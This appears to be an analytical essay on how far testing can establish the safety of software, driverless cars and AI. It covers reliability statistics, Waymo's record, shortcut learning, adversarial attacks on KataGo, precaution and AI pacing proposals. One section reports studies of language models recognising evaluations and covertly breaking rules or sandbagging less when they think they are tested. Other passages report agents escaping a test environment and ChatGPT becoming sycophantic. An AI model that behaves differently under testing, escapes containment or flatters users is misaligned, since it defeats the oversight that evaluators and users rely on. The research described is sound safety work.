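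The same rule applies to hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of airliners, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They don't find this unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But to show this rate by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

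Running many copies at once shortens testing, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives inputs. If a program receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can cover 1.14 million years of use in 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

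Testers who fix a fault can't carry on counting from where they left off, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Some statistical models are meant to get around this by extrapolating from the rate at which faults have turned up so far. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest are harder to find and less worth finding. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

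Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose each output by vote. But the versions, like safety barriers, can fail together. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. If such joint failures happened once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times too often for an airliner, testers would probably not see one in a century of continuous testing.

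### What people knew before the test

Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to include what they already know. In a simple case of their formula,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t),

where t₀ is the number of hours the system has run without failing and b is the strength of earlier knowledge, expressed as extra hours of the same kind. With no earlier knowledge, b is 0, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If earlier knowledge is worth a million hours, the same test raises the even-odds point from 1,000,000 hours to 1,001,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from b, so somebody has to justify b.

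Bridge engineers can justify a large b with a well-tested theory of structures, spare strength and a design that differs only slightly from earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that much of this carries over to complex software. A bridge that holds 1,000 tonnes will hold 500, but software fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some identifiable stress gets too high, so a program that handles a thousand aircraft correctly may fail on two with similar call signs.

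A company's past success is weak evidence too. If a method of writing software has met its target in all n projects so far, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that chance is 11/12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem and found their message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was correct. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what anyone could show. It is possible to justify a stronger claim about a few lines of code that shut down a reactor than about a national air traffic system.

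Regulators have responded in two ways. Under British nuclear guidelines, plant designers had to assume that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. They then had to provide other protection, so that the plant's safety did not depend on an unprovable number. Aviation authorities dropped numerical reliability targets for software and required good working practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought these practices gave far less assurance than was needed. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, includes the caveat that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

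### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars have an easier target, because human drivers have far more accidents than regulators would accept from an aircraft's computer. In the United States, 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe. This follows from the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went into public use.

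The robotaxi company Waymo has since covered almost that distance by putting its cars into service. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
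|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Luck can matter with a count that small, but even if the true average were nine, about the highest consistent with the data, it would still be 85% below the human figure.

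The record doesn't yet answer RAND's original question about deaths. Driving 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, reaching the same level of confidence would take about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison is still limited because Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, its cars sometimes travel empty, and none of the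 five areas gets much snow.

An independent study supports the main finding but gives a smaller reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The rate for all crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

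This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than the average human driver on these streets. We can draw that conclusion without an explanation of the software's individual decisions, just as a hospital can see that more patients survive on a drug without knowing how it works.

### Everything else behind the taxi record

The record comes from the whole operation, not just the learned parts of the software. People chose the cities and the roads, and engineers designed the sensors and programmed the cars to keep to the speed limit. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. When a car meets something unusual, it can ask a human agent for information. Before each new version of the software goes into service, staff test the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operation against set criteria. Waymo also writes a safety case, which is a structured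 argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The safety case matters because the software keeps changing. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which Strigini points out that RAND's calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and no single version has driven nearly that far. The miles therefore show how well the company's methods have worked, while the claim that next month's version is safe depends on tests and on engineers' judgement about what has changed. In the Bayesian formula, that judgement is part of b.

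California's new rules also rely on more than mileage. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers of ordinary-sized driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must submit a safety case. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the vehicle has fewer than one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about one per 265,000 miles, so without the safety case the test would be very weak evidence of safety.

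Waymo's millions of safe miles on city streets gave little information about how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes. The company's published comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones where people were working. Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same kind of mistake, and that the latest incidents came after it had taken corrective action.

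A crash record can also miss dangerous behaviour that seldom causes a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The federal regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update worked. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, most of the incidents under review happened after the update. A car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out in front of one, so the fault could persist for a long time without affecting the injury figures. People knew to look for this fault because they understood why the law requires drivers to stop.

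### High scores for the wrong reason

Waymo's record at least comes from real streets. Developers of most learned systems have to rely on test data, and a system can score well on it by using a clue that will be missing or misleading later. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues call rules based on such clues shortcuts, and the network that associated grass with cows had learned one.

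John Zech and colleagues published a medical example in 2018. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using about 158,000 images from three American hospital systems. They measured performance as the chance that a network rated a random patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. A network trained on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.93 on new images from those two systems, but 0.82 on images from the third, Indiana University.

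The likely reason is that the network could detect where an image came from. Another network, trained to identify the hospital system, was correct more than 99.9% of the time, using details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient high-risk would therefore have scored 0.86 on the combined test, but only 0.5 at Indiana, where every image came from the same system. The real network scored well above 0.5 at Indiana, so it had also learned to detect some signs of pneumonia, but the combined test could not show how much of its score came from them.

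Testing on ten times as many images from the first two hospital systems would have measured the 0.93 more precisely, but it would not have exposed the network's shortcut. The researchers exposed it by testing on the Indiana images, because they suspected that hospitals differ in ways a network could exploit.

Even without a misleading clue, training data may not determine how a model will behave elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). If many different models fit the training data and score equally well on the test, the training procedure picks one of them more or less by accident.

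To measure the effect, they trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, photographs and procedure, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged about 76% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged about 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A developer could not have predicted from the ordinary scores which classifiers would do best on the pixelated photographs.

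This weakens a common argument from past success. If one version of a model has worked well in a hospital for a year, a retrained version with the same design and test score may still behave differently on unusual patients. D'Amour and colleagues recommend extra tests for the particular properties users need. Developers can choose among the 50 classifiers by testing them on pixelated photographs, but they will only know to run that test if they expect such photographs.

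### Go programs that lost to weak players

The board game Go allows much more thorough testing than medicine does. The rules never change, it is always clear who won, and a program can play itself tens of millions of times. KataGo, one of the best programs, became far stronger than any human player by playing itself.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they report that this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker was not good at Go, and amateur players could beat it.

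The attacker's best method was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo kept rating its position as winning until it was too late to save the ring, and then lost all of those stones at once. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, without a computer's help during play.

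KataGo's earlier record was accurate for the opponents it had faced. Strong players rarely build such rings, and KataGo rarely built them when it played itself, so millions of games contained almost no information about them. Neither the 3/n rule nor a conformal guarantee holds when an opponent picks the cases, because a position that would come up by chance once in a billion games can then come up in every game.

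Knowing about the weakness was not enough to remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers trained another version through nine rounds of finding a new attacker and teaching the program to resist it. They also built a program with a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old type. Some defences worked well against attackers the programs had already met, but newly trained attackers beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the ring.

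No defence in that study held against a new attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that programs need to train against a wider variety of attacks and generalise better from each. Their results are evidence against the idea that developers can make a system robust just by finding its failures and adding them to the training data. A human player who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the danger in a ring of another shape, but the retrained programs often could not.

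The work also supports the other side of the argument in one respect, because Wang and colleagues found the weakness without explaining how KataGo's network functions. They used an automatic search, which needed only many games against the program and a clear definition of losing. When a system can be tested many times and failure is clearly defined, a determined search for failures is much better evidence of its worst behaviour than a long run of ordinary successes.

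### Models that recognise a test

Both ordinary tests and searches for failures rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Volkswagen deliberately made some of its diesel cars behave differently. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in these cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on while they were under way. The results were accurate for the test conditions, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

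Nobody has to write such a rule for a language model. The text it learns from includes descriptions of AI tests, and many tests have recognisable features, such as an invented company or a temptation that seems too convenient. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected conversations and task records from tests and real use, then asked models to tell them apart. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. They were more accurate on records of a model using software tools to carry out a task than on ordinary conversations.

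A model might recognise a test and still behave as usual, so researchers have also looked for changes in behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and colleagues gave models chances to break rules secretly, for example by withholding information or deliberately doing poor work. Many of the models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and rule-breaking was less common when that reasoning mentioned that the situation was probably a test. To check whether the recognition itself made a difference, the researchers edited the written reasoning. Removing remarks about testing made rule-breaking more common, and adding them made it less common.

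Training against rule-breaking greatly reduced it in these tests, but also made the models mention testing more often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better rather than behaving better in general, though Schoen and colleagues could not say exactly how much.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests as tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000. A developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If that happens, the developer would conclude from the 3/n rule that the model fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, when the true rate is ten times that. If the model recognised every test, a million clean results would lower the calculated limit to 3 in a million, but the model would still break the rule in 1% of real tasks.

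Shortcuts and underspecification mislead testers because the test data lack something that matters in use. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the results would be wrong even if the test data matched real tasks in every respect except the clues that give the test away. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use, but a more capable model may pick up on subtler clues. They can also monitor the model's behaviour after release, which produces a record of real use like Waymo's, but this reveals failures only after they have affected someone. Some researchers instead try to detect inside the model whether it recognises a test, which requires at least a partial explanation of how the model works.

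## When is learning from failure too dangerous?

Developers can learn from failure by watching a system in use and repairing the faults they find, but only if each failure leaves somebody able to learn from it. Taleb's argument for tinkering depends on the same condition, because a tinkerer who has lost everything can't pay for the next trial, however promising it is.

### Ruin

If each trial carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, the chance of ruin at some point in n trials is

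1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 trials this is about 63%. The gains from the successful trials make no difference to it.

Averages can hide the risk of ruin. Suppose a gambler stakes all her money on every round, with a 99% chance of doubling it and a 1% chance of losing it. Her expected wealth nearly doubles each round, but after 500 rounds fewer than 1 in 100 such gamblers have any money left. The average is high only because those few have doubled their money 500 times.

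Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that people accumulate risks of ruin one at a time. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin seems reasonable as a one-off. Once people have survived it, the next one seems just as reasonable, but over 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 63%. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

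Repeated trials need not make ruin almost certain if people get better at avoiding it. If the first trial carries a 1% risk and each later trial is half as risky as the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many trials there are. What people learn between trials can therefore matter more than how many trials they run. But they need a reason to believe the risk is falling, and a clean record alone is weak evidence of that.

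### Local harm and spreading harm

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible harm before anyone has proved it. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a mild version, which states that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

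Taleb and colleagues' version is stricter but covers fewer cases. If an action might cause severe harm to the public worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. The people who propose it must supply the proof, because evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful.

The rule applies only to harm that spreads and can't be reversed. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake doesn't lead others to step into traffic. In a connected system, one failure can set off others. Before the 2008 financial crisis, financial firms depended heavily on one another, and the calm period since the 1980s had provided little evidence of how far a failure could spread. Losses in such systems have "fat tails", meaning a single event can outweigh all the others combined. Where harm stays local or the tails are thin, Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary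 risk management.

Taleb and colleagues use nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops as their two main examples. A reactor accident can be terrible, but researchers have studied the dangers extensively, and a small amount of nuclear power threatens a region rather than the planet. Governments can therefore weigh its risks and benefits. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on GM crops because modified plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody could then undo the change. Farmers also plant these crops on an enormous scale, and in 2014 almost 90% of the maize in the United States was genetically modified.

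Taleb and colleagues would add barriers where possible to stop harm from spreading, so that people can keep experimenting locally. They see this as compatible with tinkering, because others can learn from a local failure but not from a global one.

They also claim that analysts can tell whether harm could spread by looking at how a system's parts are connected, without knowing what the harm would be. When the biologist Trevor Charles asked for examples, they pointed in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) to panics in markets, surges in power grids and infections in populations. The mechanisms differ, but in each case harm passes between connected parts. They also dismissed many of his requests for biological citations as a "carpenter fallacy". They argued that someone who wants to know the odds at roulette should ask a probabilist and not a carpenter, but the probabilist's answer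 is right only if the carpenter made a fair wheel.

### Does the principle forbid too much?

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) had already called strong versions of the principle "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against risky choices forbids them all. Taleb and colleagues largely avoid this problem by limiting their rule to global ruin, which most choices cannot cause.

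The difficulty returns when every option carries some risk of ruin. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, and a 1 in 2 chance of extinction counts as no worse than a 1 in a billion chance. They advise removing the activity that creates the threat rather than adding a remedy with dangers of its own. This is sensible for pollution, but there is no activity to remove when the threat is an asteroid.

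Many defenders of precaution therefore allow some trade-offs, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves that two natural ways of allowing them conflict with plausible rules for rational choice.

A planner who ignores small differences in the risk of catastrophe can end up with circular preferences. Suppose the planner ignores differences below 1 in a million, and policies A, B and C carry risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in a million. Each policy brings slightly more ordinary benefit than the one before. The planner prefers B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.6 in a million to the risk, but prefers A to C, because C's risk is 1.2 in a million higher than A's.

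The other way is to ignore any risk below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in a million, a hundred policies with independent risks of 0.5 in a million would each pass, though together they carry a risk of about 50 in a million. To avoid this, the planner would have to judge all policies at once, which Stefánsson considers impossible in practice. Defenders can reject his rules of rational choice, and his results don't cover cases where people cannot say which outcomes are more likely.

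Biologists have mostly disputed the claim that the precautionary principle applies to GM crops. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* (Tagliabue, 2015), a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, denies that any GM plant can spread uncontrollably across the planet and argues that GM crops have too little in common to form one class of risk. Breeders can produce maize that tolerates a weedkiller by inserting a gene or by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation, but Taleb and colleagues single out the first method. The Parrott Lab, a crop laboratory at the University of Georgia, adds that no plant species grows everywhere and that there is no known way for genes to spread widely enough to cause a global crop failure. A milder review by the NESS (2014), a sceptics' society, called the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute and biologically naive.

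Taleb and colleagues' own evidence shows how much depends on the biology. In their reply to Charles, they cite a US National Academy of Sciences ranking of breeding methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Mutation by chemicals or radiation ranked as the most likely, above every form of genetic engineering. They respond that the ranking concerned genetic effects and that the order might differ for whole organisms and ecosystems. That may be true, but only biologists could determine whether it does.

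A map of the connections between fields isn't enough to tell how far harm will spread. Suppose each affected field passes the harm on to R other fields on average. If R is 0.9, one failure affects about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 fields in total and then dies out. If R is 1.1, the harm can keep spreading until no unaffected fields are left. The roads, winds and seed sales that link the fields could be the same in both cases. An analyst can rule out spreading harm without knowing any biology if there are no links, but otherwise somebody has to estimate R.

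Taleb and colleagues could reply that nobody should plant a crop until its supporters have shown that R is below 1. But this rule would forbid anything that is widely connected and poorly understood, including many things that have turned out to be harmless.

### Stress as a way to improve AI

Some researchers want learned systems to benefit from failures that are small enough to survive. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that a system which passes a fixed set of safety tests will fall behind as its surroundings change. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare and difficult conditions, in simulation or on a small scale, and to use the results to widen the range of conditions the systems can handle.

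They measure progress by a "robustness gap". Let V(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in the real environment. If π* is the best policy for the real environment and π† is the policy that looks best in the environment as the system or its developers perceive it, the gap is

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†).

Suppose a delivery robot can drive over a hill for a reward of 8 or through a tunnel for a reward of 10. The tunnel floods on 1% of trips, which destroys the robot and gives a reward of −1,000. The robot's model leaves out flooding, so it chooses the tunnel. The tunnel's true expected reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the gap between the hill and the tunnel is 8 − (−0.1) = 8.1.

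Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if the average gap falls over time and fragile if it rises. Their definition, unlike Taleb's, allows for learning, but a falling average does not show that the system will survive its next failure. For example, gaps of 10, 6 and 2 bring the average down from 10 to 6, but the robot could still drown on the next trip.

They also write that catastrophic surprises are "inevitable" in complex environments, which is more than their theorems prove. Their main theorem states that for any environment with at least three states and two steps, there is a possible misperception that makes a disastrous policy look best. This doesn't mean that every agent in such an environment will have that misperception.

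A second result gives a minimum size for the gap. If the robot misjudges its chosen policy by at least c, misjudges the truly best policy by at most e, and believes the chosen one to be better by at most d, then

Δ ≥ c − (d + e).

In the example, c is 10.1, d is 2 and e is 0, so the gap is at least 8.1, which is its exact value. But the result assumes that the robot has badly misjudged its policy and doesn't show how often that happens.

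Nobody can calculate Δ without knowing the real environment, so Jin and Lee suggest instead comparing the system with the best model people can build. If that model also leaves out flooding, the measured gap is zero while the real one remains 8.1. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable method for shrinking the gap when catastrophes are rare and conditions change abruptly.

### A test on groups of language models

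In their 2026 experiment, de la Chica and colleagues looked for an earlier sign that stress might be useful. They wrote 50 questions about the risks facing a bank and 10 harder versions of each. A single model and four arrangements of several model calls answered all 550, and an automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. They found worse answers alongside a favourable score on a test based on Jensen's inequality.

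| Arrangement | Quality, ordinary questions | Quality, harder questions | Fall in quality | Jensen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.83 | 0.57 | 32% | 0.079 |
| Team of specialists | 0.81 | 0.55 | 33% | 0.087 |
| Debate | 0.83 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.078 |
| Debate with a controller | 0.82 | 0.55 | 33% | 0.081 |
| Independent analysts | 0.84 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.098 |

The Jensen score is the spread of the stress each arrangement appeared to experience minus the spread of the stress the researchers applied. They counted any score above 0.01 as favourable. The independent analysts had the highest score but also the largest fall in quality. The single model scored slightly higher than the debate, so the favourable result did not depend on having several agents.

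The researchers inferred the apparent stress from the judge's marks, using a fitted model that explained less than half of the variation in them. More importantly, none of the arrangements had a chance to learn from the harder questions. A direct test would let one copy of a system learn from stressful questions and another from ordinary ones, then give both a new kind of stress. Learning from one kind of stress may not protect a system against another. Versions of the Go program KataGo that had trained against known attacks still lost most of their games to new attacks.

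### Breaking software on purpose

One way software engineers learn from small failures is fault injection. They deliberately cause a fault, such as a lost connection, and check whether the rest of the system keeps working. Netflix began doing this around 2010 with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

The practice seems to have helped in September 2014, when Amazon had to restart many of the computers it rented to Netflix. Netflix's engineers reported in *A State of Xen* that the restarts affected 218 of more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 of those did not restart. Automatic repairs replaced the 22, and customers lost no service. A single episode can't show how Netflix would have done without the practice, but the engineers had not arranged this fault.

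Fault injection was safe for Netflix because other servers held copies of the same data. If a company shut down the only server with its customer records, it might learn the same lesson but lose the records. Engineers also choose which faults to inject, so they mainly learn about kinds of failure they have already imagined.

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users, watch for trouble and then widen the release. Suppose a program has a million users and a fault that would harm 1 in 1,000 of them. A release to 1% of users would harm about 10 people instead of 1,000, and would almost certainly give developers at least one case to notice. If the fault harms only 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the first stage harms nobody and so does not reveal the fault. If a harm takes a month to appear and full release follows after a week, everyone will have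 the new version before anyone sees the problem.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, rather than in stages, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company already released new versions of its main program gradually, but not smaller updates like this one. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and many had to be fixed by hand. CrowdStrike then began to release the smaller updates in stages too.

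### Can a limit replace understanding?

All of these practices are safe only if the worst failure is small. The main objection to Taleb's argument is that a convex payoff can't replace understanding, because people need understanding to know that the payoff is convex. A payoff is favourable only if losses stay small in every case, including cases nobody has seen, and a record of small losses can't establish this. To believe that losses have a limit, people need an account of how the system can fail, what it can damage and how the damage can spread. That account is a large part of a designer's understanding.

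Taleb's defenders can reply that the limit may lie outside the system, as it does for a gambler who bets a fixed stake. Somebody still has to understand the limit, but that may be much easier than understanding the system.

This reply works well for a robot arm that learns by trial and error inside a locked cage. The people in charge need to know how far the arm can reach, how hard it can throw things and whether anything in the cage can burn. They also need a power switch outside the cage. They don't need to know how the arm's neural network chooses a movement, and they can let the arm fail thousands of times if they accept some broken parts.

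The cage would be useless, however, if the danger came through a network cable, because isolation depends on how well someone has identified the ways out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into outside companies' systems. An accident is unlikely to happen through one obscure gap in a barrier, but a capable agent searching for a way to score higher may well find that gap. Developers can therefore set a limit without knowing how an agent works inside, but they need a good idea of what it can do.

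A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is much harder to contain. Its copies share faults, so they can all fail together. Suppose 1,000 different systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing today. On average 10 fail, and the number is rarely far from 10. If they are instead 1,000 copies of one system, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. The average is still 10, but if total harm grows as the square of the number of failures, the average harm is about 91 times as large.

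OpenAI can limit such harm by withdrawing a version that runs on its own computers. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It started to reverse the change within days.

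Being able to withdraw the update limited how long the harm lasted, and it didn't require anyone to explain the network. But the small trial failed as a safeguard because it measured users' approval, which flattery increases. Someone who had thought about how the model might go wrong would have known to measure something else. Withdrawing a version also can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, and it is impossible once a developer has published a model for anyone to copy.

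### Proposals to pace AI development

In 2026 people inside AI companies began to argue for slowing the whole field, so that there are fewer dangerous trials before researchers understand the systems better. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

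Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his position had hardened partly because AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the escape from OpenAI's test environment also worried him. He warned that within 6 to 12 months more capable agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two would give researchers time to study how models work inside, test them and make them follow human intentions more reliably.

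OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing is needed. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to agree on a common framework immediately.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to help train the next. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) also lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent auditors with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

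The case for pacing depends on what people learn while they wait, because waiting by itself only postpones the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Ten generations then carry a total risk of nearly 10%, whether they take two years or twenty. If researchers use each wait to halve the risk of the next generation, the total falls to about 2%. The case also depends on other companies waiting, since one company's delay does little if its rivals run the same trials.

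Some opponents think the plan gives too much power to the wrong people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that everything would depend on a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy. He also expects the rules to protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers. His first objection resembles the engineers' worry about barriers that can all fail from the same cause, and it would apply less to a plan with several independent checks.

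Others think the plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

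If such AI could cause irreversible harm worldwide, a ban is closer to Taleb and colleagues' principle than a waiting period is. A ban forbids developers to proceed, whereas the waiting period ends after 90 days unless a regulator has found a reason to extend it. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. This repeats Sunstein's objection that holding back has its own dangers.

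The two sides also disagree about how much researchers can learn in the time available. Ninety days of testing could reveal many faults, but not those whose harm takes a year to appear or those that appear only when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Amodei wants to spend part of the extra time on interpretability, which might reveal some of those faults before they cause harm.

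## Does explaining how a neural network works make it safer?

Proposals to spend extra time on interpretability assume that people who can explain a network will be able to make it safer. Machine learning researchers have argued for years about what explanation is worth, but they mean two different things by it. Some want to know why a training method produces networks that work, and others want to know what a particular trained network is doing. Someone could have a perfect theory of training without noticing that a network had linked grass to cows, or find that link without knowing why training works.

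### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Google's Ali Rahimi accepted a test-of-time award at a leading machine learning conference and said in his talk that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied on methods they couldn't explain. One of his examples was a network whose error rate jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% after someone changed how the software rounded numbers.

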